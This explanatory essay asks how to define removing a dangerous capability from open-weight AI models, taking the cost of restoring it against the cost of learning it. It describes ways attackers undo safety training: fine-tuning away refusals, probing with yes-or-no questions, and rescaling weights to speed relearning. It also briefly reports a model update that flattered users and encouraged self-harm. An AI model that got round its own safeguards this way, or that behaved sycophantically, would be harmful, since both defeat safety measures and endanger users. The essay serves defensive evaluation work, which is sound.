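# Defining the removal of an AI capability by what it would cost an attacker to restore it

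## Removing a capability, and why public weights make it hard to prove

Removing a capability from an AI model means changing the model, or its training, so that it can no longer do something it otherwise could. Developers most want to remove dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Claims of removal are hard to check, and they matter most when the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to alter.

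### Weights, training and release

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. They determine what text the model produces in reply to a given input. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model processes up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to make the assistant decline certain requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model.

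Many companies keep their weights private and sell access through a website or a programming interface. They can screen questions, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out badly. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control, because anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because existing copies keep working even if the developer stops distributing the model. Shipping a filter alongside the weights also does little, since the user can switch it off. Any remaining protection has to be in the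 weights themselves, which the attacker also has. The best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months, according to *MIT Technology Review* reporting summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

### Refusal, suppression and removal

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that answers hazardous virology questions. Here, having a "capability" means reaching a specified score on a specified test when the model is used in a specified way. For example, the model might answer 70% of a set of virology questions correctly when someone simply asks them.

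The developer could train the model to refuse virology questions, and fine-tuning on examples of declined requests does this fairly well. However, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cite evidence that most of the effect of such training comes from changing the first few tokens of the reply. Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals with a small fine-tuning run or a single edit, because the capability is still in the parameters.

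Suppression goes further than refusal, because a suppressed model fails the virology test even when nothing makes it decline to answer. It picks wrong options or produces gibberish. The term describes only the model's behavior, not how easily someone could restore the correct answers.

A capability has been removed only if restoring it would cost an attacker about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. Shah and colleagues call this the "gold standard" for this kind of work. Suppose two virology models give the same wrong answers to every question. If one recovers after an afternoon of fine-tuning and the other has to learn the subject from the beginning, only the second has lost the capability by this definition.

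Developers have two main ways of going beyond training a model to refuse. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. A common version scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on ordinary text roughly the same. Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered data with a list of keywords, followed in some runs by an automatic classifier, and trained models from scratch on what was left. Their filtered models did poorly on biology questions asked without supporting material, but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The definition of a capability therefore has to state how people will use the model, since a model that lacks a capability when working from memory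 can have it when connected to a search engine.

### What WMDP measures

Most studies in this area measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced. It is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written by specialists. The first version had 4,157 questions; the current one has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, according to *ICCU* (2026). Publishing dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm, so the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. Li and colleagues had some evidence that this substitute works. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tested scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

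WMDP is good at separating what a model knows from what it is willing to answer. Models rarely refuse its questions, which look fairly harmless, and the scoring can bypass a refusal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), for example, takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, even if a refusal would have been more likely. Training the virology model to refuse might therefore leave its WMDP score unchanged.

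Low and high scores can both mislead. Blind guessing earns 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on the biology questions, so a score in the forties need not reflect any knowledge of biology. They built cleaned-up versions of the test for this reason. The open-weight models compared in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) score between 78% and 86% on biology, but this doesn't show that they can guide an amateur to a weapon. Li and colleagues warned from the start that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to put the pieces together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes the chemistry questions as a forced-choice test of knowledge that does not establish a capability for operational misuse.

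Li and colleagues were more confident about low scores, writing that a model that does badly on WMDP likely lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. That inference is reasonable for a model nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one deliberately trained to do badly on such questions.

### Why failing to find knowledge does not show that it is gone

Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, ran their tests on harmless facts. They trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 questions set aside for testing, such as the capital of Canada. They then used a much weaker model to generate possible answers, asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about each one, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When the true answer was on the list, this method identified it 90.8% of the time on average with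 the refusing models, compared with 96.2% with the original model.

Over all 159 facts, the method got 83.7% right and the weaker model's own majority answer got 85.2%, so an attacker would have gained nothing by using the method. The researchers had also looked at some of the facts while designing the experiment. But the result is quite good evidence that a model can appear to lack knowledge it still has. These models seemed to know no geography on the obvious test, and changing the question format was enough to show that they knew some.

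The same thing happened with RMU, the best-known unlearning method, which grew out of the one Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP. In the eight models that Proud and Fram edited at the deepest layer they tried, scores on a test that ranked possible completions by likelihood fell to between 0.47 and 0.60, but yes-or-no questions still identified the true answer for every fact. The knowledge survived even though these edits damaged the models' other abilities more than the researchers were prepared to accept.

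A test that looks inside the model might not depend on question format. Li and colleagues tried this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took to suggest that unlearning had done more than hide the knowledge. In a small trial with one question from each subject, they also ran an automated search for prompts that would force out an answer. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one.

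Later work on RMU suggests the opposite. According to Proud and Fram, Łucki and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on unrelated data restores its benchmark score. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by Doshi and Stickland. Unrelated text cannot have taught these models the missing facts, so the facts, or most of what the models needed to reconstruct them, must still have been in the weights. A linear probe can miss this information because it detects only what can be read out linearly.

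Finding information in a model is much stronger evidence than failing to find it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most left the supposedly forgotten information recoverable from the models' intermediate layers, which proves that those methods did not remove it. A failed search cannot prove that information is absent, because it rules out only the places and formats it covered.

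This is the main reason researchers began measuring how much training it takes to restore a capability. They train the model on relevant examples and track how fast its score recovers, so they don't have to guess where the knowledge is stored. A model that still holds the knowledge should need very little training. Proud and Fram suppressed a model's ability to write programs in Perl. Five of their runs edited only one layer and kept the damage to neighbouring skills within set limits. In all five, eight training examples were enough to recover at least half of the lost performance. A model is unlikely to learn that much Perl from eight examples, which suggests that it still held the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) quantifies recovery by counting how many tokens of biomedical text it takes to bring a treated model to the level of a model whose developers filtered nothing.

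Asking what recovery would cost is also more practical than asking whether it is possible. As Proud and Fram note, an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights could make recovery impossible. A developer can only make it expensive. Measuring the cost still leaves some of the earlier problem, because even if one attack proves expensive, someone else might find a cheaper one. Only a proof covering every permitted attack would rule that out.

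### The older, legal meaning of unlearning

The term "unlearning" referred to removing personal data from a model before it was applied to weapons, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data as well as the data itself, though lawyers still dispute that reading (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Destroying a whole model because one person asked for deletion would be extreme, and retraining it without that person's records is very expensive, so machine unlearning began as a search for a cheaper way to get the same result.

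Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data. The developer names an exact set of training records to forget, and unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained on everything else. They would use other names for refusal, suppression and the editing of facts. They classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression rather than unlearning, and they complain that papers often claim to have removed the influence of data when they have shown only that a model stopped answering.

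A model can meet the legal standard without losing the capability, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the developer of the virology model deletes one paper on designing new viruses from the training data and retrains. By the legal standard, this is perfect unlearning. The model may still answer the hazardous questions by drawing on other papers that describe the same work or by generalising from ordinary virology, and Yoon and colleagues accept that it should answer if the remaining data contain the information. If the developer instead scrambles the model until it produces nonsense on every virology question, it no longer answers the hazardous ones. But it fails the legal standard because it does not resemble a retrained model, which would still know plenty of harmless virology.

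A more basic difficulty is that the legal sense of removal requires a list of records, and "hazardous virology" is not a list. Bogen and colleagues stress that removal in the strict sense applies to individual pieces of data and cannot target patterns a model has learned across many of them. Somebody has to decide where dangerous knowledge ends and ordinary science begins, which Yoon and colleagues rightly call a question of policy.

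They also consider the objection that it is enough for a model not to answer. They agree that this is often true when the aim is only to control what a system outputs, but not when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model, which anyone can make once the weights are public. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a large model just for comparison. In that case, they say, a developer should name the best available substitute or claim less.

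Their proposal about vocabulary may not catch on. Work on hazardous capabilities still uses "unlearning" in the broad sense, and Yoon and colleagues would accept qualifiers if each one came with a definite guarantee. Their insistence on a reference model is more useful here. One test they recommend fine-tunes the treated model and checks whether the forgotten material comes back in a way that it does not for a model that never saw it. This test already compares restoration costs. A hobbyist with one graphics card and a laboratory with a private archive of virology papers would face very different costs in restoring the same model, and whether either cost is large depends on what it would cost to teach another model the same thing. A developer who says that a capability is gone because restoring it would cost too much therefore needs to specify who would restore it, what resources they would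 have, and what the cost is being compared with.

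## The demand that restoring cost as much as learning from scratch

Several research groups have tried to define removal as a standard that a model can pass or fail. Most compare the cost of restoring a capability with the cost of teaching it to a model that lacks it. They disagree about which costs to count, how strong an attacker to assume and which model to use for comparison, so a model can pass one group's standard and fail another's.

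### Models that attackers would rather not use

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted developers to release models that stay useful for ordinary purposes but are so hard to misuse that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". The leak of Meta's Llama model had convinced them that weights tend to get out even when a developer restricts access. In their method, called task blocking, the developer picks a harmful task, collects examples of it, and trains the model so that later fine-tuning on that task works poorly.

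"Scratch" here means starting from a model with random weights. Henderson and colleagues split what an attacker needs into data and compute because a pretrained model can help in two ways. When examples of the harmful task are scarce, the pretrained model scores better after training on the same few examples. When examples are plentiful, even a model with random weights may eventually learn the task, and the pretrained model's main advantage is that it needs less compute.

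For scarce data, they define what an attacker with n examples gains from having the model:

gain(n) = best score starting from the released weights − best score starting from random weights

In both cases the attacker has the same n examples, tries every fine-tuning procedure in an allowed set and keeps the best result. The number of procedures in the set roughly represents the attacker's resources. An ideal self-destructing model has an average gain of zero or less across the dataset sizes tested. Averaging is a weakness because a negative gain at 200 examples could offset a positive gain at 20, which is the only gain that matters to an attacker with 20 examples. Requiring a gain of zero or less at every size would be safer.

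For plentiful data, they fix a score p and define how much computing the model saves:

saving(p) = computing needed from random weights − computing needed from the released weights

This second quantity could be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, hours, or the number of settings the attacker has to try. They left measuring it to future work, so their experiment is only about data.

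In each round of their training method, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The algorithm then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have been less effective, while also training the model on the task it is supposed to keep. Yes-or-no tasks need an extra correction. A model that gets every answer wrong has in effect learned the task, since an attacker only has to flip the answers.

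The researchers tested this on BERT-tiny, a small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to keep identifying each person's profession but become hard to train to identify their gender. With the original text, a randomly initialized model could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after seeing 10 examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for the procedure to block. The researchers therefore made the task harder by replacing all the pronouns with "they" and "their". They ran the blocking procedure for 50,000 steps and then attacked the result, searching over 50 fine-tuning runs and repeating the search six times. They also let the attacker tune its settings on the full evaluation set, an assumption generous to the attacker.

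After fine-tuning, the blocked model was about as bad at identifying gender as a random model, at every dataset size. Rehearsing 16 steps of attack was enough to achieve this, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which strips information about gender from the model's internal activity without rehearsing fine-tuning, made no apparent difference. The blocked model was still good at identifying professions, and even beat ordinary BERT-tiny when there were few examples, partly because the blocking procedure had included training on professions.

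This is a clear success on the data measure, but only for one tiny model and one harmful task that the developer knew about in advance. Henderson and colleagues left stronger fine-tuning methods to future work and didn't test whether the blocked model could still learn new harmless tasks. They noted that an attacker could escape the block by resetting parts of the network, or in the extreme case most of it, but accepted this because resetting also destroys much of the pretrained model's value.

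### Immunization against a limited budget

Researchers at Dalhousie University and elsewhere proposed a longer list of conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). Their attacker has plenty of harmful examples but too little computing power to train a large language model from scratch. The developer chooses a measure of harmfulness and a maximum acceptable score, for instance the score of the safe model before any attack. A model is "immunized" if it meets these conditions:

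- Resistance, which can be strong or weak. Under strong resistance, harmfulness never passes the limit, however many steps the attacker trains for. Under weak resistance it eventually does, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: the model performs about as well on harmless tasks as it did before the developer immunized it.
- Generalization: the defence also works against harmful examples that the developer did not have. These might come from the same domain or, in the harder version, from a different one, as when the developer immunizes against toxic text and the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers.
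- Trainability: other people can still fine-tune the model on harmless tasks in roughly the usual number of steps. This one is optional, but without it many people with no bad intentions would want to undo the defence.

The condition for strong resistance is a bit unclear. Its description in words calls for protection against an unlimited number of training steps, but its formula only covers steps up to the attacker's compute budget. The unlimited version also fits poorly with an attacker who lacks the compute to train from scratch, because someone with unlimited steps could do that.

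Weak resistance compares the cost of restoring a capability with the attacker's budget, not with the cost of learning it from scratch. Suppose restoring a capability costs $10,000 and learning it from scratch costs $1 million. The model weakly resists an attacker with $5,000, although the capability is still there. Weak resistance is therefore useful for judging a particular threat, but not for determining whether a capability is gone. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, set a similar goal. They want to change the model before release so that harmful fine-tuning takes as many steps as possible, and they too leave out attackers who can train a model from scratch.

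The 2024 paper includes a small demonstration on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the researchers used the original model's average of 1.22 as the limit. They applied a simple defence, then fine-tuned the model on 300 harmful examples for 75 steps, and the average was still 1.22. By then the model was producing strings of disconnected words, which is acceptable to the defender because the attacker can't use them. But the defence also stopped the model from learning a harmless task, and a slightly higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) apparently defeated it. The researchers say the experiment shows neither strong nor weak resistance, mainly because the attack was so short.

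### As costly as scratch, or costlier

The "gold standard" of Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also compares the cost of restoring a capability with the cost of learning it, but it is looser than the definition in *Self-Destructing Models* because the comparison is with any model that never developed the capability. That could be a model with random weights or a fluent model that knows plenty of ordinary biology and lacks only virology, and the second would be far easier to teach. Shah and colleagues also don't specify the unit of cost or how similar the two costs have to be.

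They treat the gold standard as an ideal and think partial progress is worth having. They argue that anything that raises the cost of restoring a capability reduces the risk, particularly for closed models that people can reach only through the developer's interface. They say it is contested whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge, but they expect suppressing it to help somewhat when the developer keeps the weights. An attacker who fine-tunes through the developer's interface pays for every job and may get caught, so a modest increase in cost provides more protection there than it would if the attacker used their own machines.

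In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) want fine-tuning a protected model on a forbidden task to cost at least as much as training from scratch. In one experiment, they tried to prevent an image classifier from being adapted to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained each model for 20 passes through the data. A model that started with random weights reached 62.7% accuracy, and the unprotected classifier reached about 85% when all its weights could change. The protected classifier reached only 10.4% to 15.2%, depending on the fine-tuning method, compared with 10% for random guessing. The protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

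Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, make a similar demand for linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Their attacker keeps the model's internal features fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top, using gradient descent, the standard method of improving weights in small steps. Gradient descent can be slow when the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction like a bowl, then after t steps

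squared distance to the best weights ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start

The right-hand side halves about every 7 steps when κ = 10 and about every 693 steps when κ = 1,000. Zheng and colleagues compare κ for training on the model's features with κ for training directly on the raw input data, which represents learning from scratch. They call a model immunized if using its features gives an attacker a much larger κ on the harmful task, while κ on the ordinary task is no larger than on raw data and the model still performs well.

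But a large κ doesn't guarantee a slow attack. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the formula gives only an upper limit on the distance remaining, and real training can end up far below it. Proving that restoration is slow would require a lower limit on that distance.

### A common template

All these proposals can be fitted into one template. The version here is a synthesis, and none of the researchers states it in this form. Anyone making a removal claim has to choose:

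- a capability test and a pass mark, such as 70% on a set of virology questions with no reference material in the prompt;
- how much usefulness the developer may sacrifice;
- an attack family, meaning all the methods and resources the attacker may use;
- a baseline model that lacks the capability.

Call the restoration cost R. It is the least that any attack in the family must spend to bring the released model up to the pass mark. Call the learning cost L. It is the least that the same methods must spend to bring the baseline model up to the same mark. The developer has removed the capability to degree r if

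R ≥ r × L

and the model has lost no more usefulness than the developer allowed. The gold standard is r close to 1. If the capability comes back for a hundredth of the learning cost, r is at most 0.01.

R is a minimum, so a single attack that needs few resources is enough to refute a claim of removal. L is also a minimum, so both sides can distort r. A developer can make r look high by attacking the released model half-heartedly, and a critic can make it look low by training the baseline badly. Henderson and colleagues avoid this by giving the attacker the same search budget in both cases. Allowing more kinds of attack can only lower R, but it may also lower L, so r could rise or fall.

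*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much r depends on these choices. The researchers taught BERT-tiny a task, scrubbed it from the model, and counted the training steps needed to recover it. The scrubbed models took 252 steps on average. A pretrained model that had never learned the task took 75, and a model with random weights had still not learned it after 1,000. So r is about 3.4 against the pretrained baseline and at most about 0.25 against the random one.

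The choice of attack family mattered just as much. One of the scrubbed models took 280 training steps to restore, but only 25 after a function-preserving rescaling, which changes the weights in a way that leaves every output the same but alters further training. That comparison comes from a single run, and a fair ratio would require trying the same rescaling on the baseline. Still, leaving rescaling out of the attack family would have made the estimate of that model's restoration cost, in training steps, about eleven times too high.

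The proposals fill in the template as follows.

| Proposal | What it measures | Attack family | Comparison | Usefulness to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Score from fixed data; computing to reach a fixed score | Fine-tuning, with a search over settings | Random weights | Similar performance on wanted tasks |
| *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* | Training steps to reach a harmfulness limit | Supervised fine-tuning by someone who cannot afford to train from scratch | None; the attacker's budget instead | Similar performance on harmless tasks; trainability optional |
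| Shah and colleagues | Cost, in no stated unit | Open, but includes malicious fine-tuning | A model that never developed the capability | Not part of the definition |
| Deng and colleagues | Performance after a fixed amount of training | A range of fine-tuning methods, optimizers and settings | Random weights | Added error on the original task below a set tolerance |
| Zheng and colleagues | Condition number, as a stand-in for training speed | A linear classifier on fixed features | Raw input data | Similar performance on the original task |

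The pass mark may be the hardest part to choose. Shah and colleagues point out that a threshold such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon is quite abstract. Someone has to decide which weapons count and how much help is too much, and nobody can run the real test. Researchers therefore have to measure r on a substitute test, and it could be close to 1 on a multiple-choice exam but much lower for the skill people worry about.

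The template also has to specify what state the model must be in after the attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues allow for a rule that an attack succeeds only if the model keeps its other abilities. This rule makes R look higher, and whether it is reasonable depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a general research assistant needs those abilities, but someone who only wants answers about viruses may accept a model that has lost unrelated ones, such as writing poetry.

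Strict unlearning makes a related but different demand, that the unlearned model match a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues accept that if the deleted data gave the model a capability, and the retrained model lacks it, the unlearned model must lose it too. If the two models' weights were statistically indistinguishable, every attack would cost the same on both, and r would be 1 with the retrained model as the baseline. Matching outputs would not be enough, because the rescaled BERT-tiny had the same outputs as before and recovered eleven times faster.

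### Why starting over sets an upper limit

The attacker's option of training a new model puts a ceiling on every definition above. Let S be the least it would cost the attacker to reach the pass mark starting from random weights. If the attack family includes starting over, then one of the available attacks costs S, and the cheapest attack cannot cost more than that:

R ≤ S

The developer can't raise S by changing the released weights, because an attacker who starts over doesn't use them. If the baseline is a model with random weights, L equals S and r can't exceed 1, so the gold standard is the best possible result. With a pretrained baseline, r can exceed 1, as it did for the scrubbed BERT-tiny, but only for attackers who can't get the baseline or a similar model, because anyone who can would start from that instead.

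Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker can train from scratch if fine-tuning the protected model does worse, so training from scratch is the attacker's worst case. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an attacker who fine-tuned the protected classifier reached at most 15.2% accuracy, while one who started from scratch reached 62.7% with the same amount of training. The gap between those figures gives no extra protection against an attacker who knows to switch to training from scratch.

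Zheng and colleagues' definition requires the harmful task to be much harder with the model's features than with the raw data. This condition can be met only because the attack family they chose requires the attacker to use the features. An attacker free to ignore them would train on the raw data and face the ordinary condition number. The result still shows that the features hinder an attacker who has to use them, but the harmful task is no harder than it was before the model existed.

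Strong resistance has the same problem, because it requires that no number of training steps ever restore the capability, and that would have to include training from scratch. The 2024 immunization paper suggests that cryptographic methods might achieve strong resistance by preventing anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. But even if the released weights were perfectly protected, someone could still train different ones. Casper and colleagues set a more modest aim for open-weight models, to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

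Hardly anyone can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so the ceiling is often too high to matter, which is why the immunization researchers leave out attackers who can. The high cost also gives the gold standard some practical value. If restoring a capability cost as much as training from random weights, an attacker who couldn't afford to train from scratch couldn't afford to restore it either. Parity with random weights would therefore guarantee weak resistance against every attacker the researchers consider, provided that both costs are in the same unit.

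But S can also be tiny. In the original biographies, a model with random weights learned to identify gender from 10 examples. If a developer had blocked that task perfectly, r would be 1, the best possible value, and an attacker would still need only 10 examples. Conversely, if training a large model from random weights costs $10 million, r = 0.01 is far from the gold standard, yet restoring the capability costs $100,000, more than many attackers have. A developer who reports r without giving R in dollars, examples or hours leaves out what most people would want to know.

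### Passing on data and failing on compute

The value of r can also depend on which resource one counts. The virology model can illustrate this with invented numbers. The developer scrubs the model, and the pass mark on the virology test is 70%. The baseline is a similar model that was never trained on virology. The world's supply of suitable training text is 100 million tokens.

The first comparison measures only data and lets the attacker use unlimited computing. The baseline needs 50 million tokens of distinct text to reach 70%, and the scrubbed model needs 48 million. The ratio is 0.96, so the scrubbed model easily passes.

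We can also measure the training needed in compute, and let the attacker use the whole library. The baseline then needs ten passes through all 100 million tokens, or one billion tokens in total. The scrubbed model needs one pass through 50 million tokens, so the ratio is 0.05 and the model falls far short of the demand. At 50 million tokens a day, training takes 20 days for the baseline and one day for the scrubbed model.

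This could happen if the scrubbing erased individual facts but left the concepts that connect them. The scrubbed model would have to read each fact again, but it would learn it on the first reading, while the baseline would need many repetitions. Whether real models behave this way would depend on the scrubbing method and has to be tested by experiment.

Which ratio matters depends on the attacker. Someone who has a powerful computer but can collect only 10 million tokens of virology text can't restore the capability, and couldn't teach it to the baseline either, so for that attacker it is effectively gone. A laboratory with the full library can restore it to the scrubbed model in a day, 19 days less than it would take to teach it to the baseline. A developer who expects both kinds of attacker should report the lower ratio.

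The blocked BERT-tiny model gave almost no advantage over random weights when examples were limited. But Henderson and colleagues did not measure how much computing it might have saved someone with plenty of examples, so it is also unclear whether the model meets the demand.

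## What "from scratch" is measured against

The learning cost depends on which model does the learning, and "from scratch" can refer to at least four starting points. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs $20,000 to restore virology to a scrubbed model. Teaching virology to a network with random weights costs $10 million, because it has to learn language first. Teaching it to a model that the developer trained in the same way, but without the virology material, costs $20,000. Teaching it to an early copy, saved before training reached the virology texts, costs $60,000. Another company has published a model that needs only $500 of extra training. Dividing the restoration cost by each learning cost gives ratios of 0.002, 1, 0.33 and 40 for the same removal.

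### Random weights

The most literal reading of "from scratch" is training from random weights, which Henderson and colleagues chose as their baseline. Against this baseline, a removal scores well only if the released model gives the attacker no head start at all. Ordinary competence in English counts against the developer just as much as leftover knowledge of virology does. A model that is useful for other things will therefore nearly always fail when the comparison is measured in compute, unless its weights hinder learning the harmful task.

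Anyone with the model's design and enough text and computing power can measure this baseline without the developer's cooperation. That is easy for a tiny model, but for a large one it means paying for a whole new training run. Researchers usually stop training the randomly initialized model early, so they know only that it needs more training than they gave it. The baseline can also make a removal look more effective than it is when the task is very easy, as with gender in the unedited biographies.

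### A never-exposed model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare unlearned models with what they call an oracle, a model trained on the original pretraining data with everything directly related to the unwanted capability perfectly filtered out. Both models have general skills, so the comparison largely isolates the contribution of the hazardous material. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a ratio of this kind, the Anamnesis Index, based on how many passes through the forgotten data a model needs to get back within a set margin of its original accuracy. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 suggests that some of the information remains.

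An experiment by Proud and Fram shows why such a control is useful. They reset a 67-million-parameter model's input representations of 140 tokens that named particular entities, which cut its recall of facts about those entities to 0.06. Transplanting the corresponding representations from another model brought recall back to 0.82. But a transplant also raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a reference model trained on text without those entities, so much of the recovered knowledge could have come from the donor model. Without the reference model, the recovery could have been mistaken for evidence that the facts had survived elsewhere in the network.

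Usually only the developer can build this baseline, since it takes the original data and a second training run. It also takes a good filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of French inside English documents. If scraps of virology get through the filter in the same way, the baseline model, which is supposed to have seen none, will learn the rest faster than it should. The baseline will then understate how hard virology is to learn from scratch, which makes the removal look better than it is.

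Yoon and colleagues suggest that developers who can't retrain could repeat the comparison on a smaller model or use the strongest copy saved before the unwanted data came in. If the data came in during fine-tuning, developers could redo only that stage.

### The same model before it acquired the capability

A saved copy of an earlier model is easy to get because the developer only has to keep the file. It works best as a baseline when the capability came from a distinct, late stage of training. If a developer fine-tuned a general model on virology and then tried to remove what it had learned, the general model is an obvious baseline, and comparing the two shows whether the removal undid the fine-tuning.

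Capabilities that develop during pretraining are harder to handle, because a model learns hazardous virology alongside ordinary biology and everything else. A copy early enough to lack the virology will also lack much of the rest. The attacker would have to teach it both, which is why teaching the early copy in the invented example costs $60,000 and makes a complete removal look partial. A later copy may already have learned some virology, which could make a partial removal look complete.

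### The best other model the attacker can download

Attackers don't have to use the developer's model at all. Henderson and colleagues make this point about restricting access to models: if an equally capable open model exists, malicious users can turn to that. Let A be the least it would cost to reach the pass mark starting from any other model the attacker can get, and R the restoration cost as before. Before the release the attacker pays A. Afterwards the attacker pays whichever of A and R is lower, so the release saves them

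max(0, A − R)

In the invented example, A is $500 and R is $20,000, so the release saves the attacker nothing. It would still save nothing if the developer had removed the capability poorly and R were $600. The comparison measures only whether the release makes the capability cheaper to obtain, not how well the developer removed it. This is the cost side of what policy researchers call marginal risk.

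Outsiders can measure A, at least roughly, by fine-tuning the models they can download. If they miss a good one, their estimate will be too high. Estimates also go out of date, because published weights stay in circulation and A tends to fall as developers release better models. A scrubbed model that once helped attackers can therefore become irrelevant without changing.

A is sometimes zero. For example, several open-weight models score above 70% on WMDP's biology questions without further training, so A is zero if 70% is the pass mark. Dividing by A is then impossible, which is a good reason to report the saving as a difference.

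### Why general competence matters

A never-exposed model can be very easy to teach. It was trained on everything except the hazardous material, and a model that already has a lot of biology knowledge needs little more training to acquire the rest. If teaching the never-exposed model virology takes an afternoon, a scrubbed model that also takes an afternoon has r = 1. The removal is then perfect by the gold standard, even though an attacker could restore the capability in an afternoon.

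Rosati and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. They fine-tuned two 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions. One model had been trained on strongly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after a median of 125 updates, and the filtered model after 150. They checked accuracy only every 25 updates, so the two medians were one check apart.

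Nothing was removed from the unfiltered model, yet its ratio measured against the filtered model is r = 125/150, or about 0.83. Because an untouched model nearly meets this standard, the standard is a weak test of removal.

That conclusion depends on the pass mark, because accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorizing them. On 100 questions kept out of training, the unfiltered model finished at 60.0% and the filtered one at 45.3%, so filtering seems to have left a gap in knowledge that this amount of training didn't close. There were only three runs of each model, but I think the filtered model learned what the attacker showed it quickly and the surrounding subject more slowly.

 

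Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining data, token by token, while trying to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology. It predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing. That figure measures how little medicine the model had learned by the end of pretraining. Teaching it medicine afterwards could take far less computing than a reader might infer from it, because the model already has the language and the biology.

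The overlap between dangerous and ordinary knowledge makes capabilities harder to remove more generally. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists dual-use knowledge among the main obstacles to removing a capability selectively. Because of this overlap, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) sets a broader goal, which also covers capabilities the model never had but could learn from new data after release. A model that was never exposed to the dangerous knowledge can fail to meet this goal, so a removal that matches such a model perfectly can fail too.

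### Matching a never-exposed model in outputs or in weights

After a capability is removed, a model can also match a never-exposed model on every visible measure and still relearn the capability more easily. Lee and colleagues tested this with a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. Their never-exposed model had the same design but saw only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the never-exposed model's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero.

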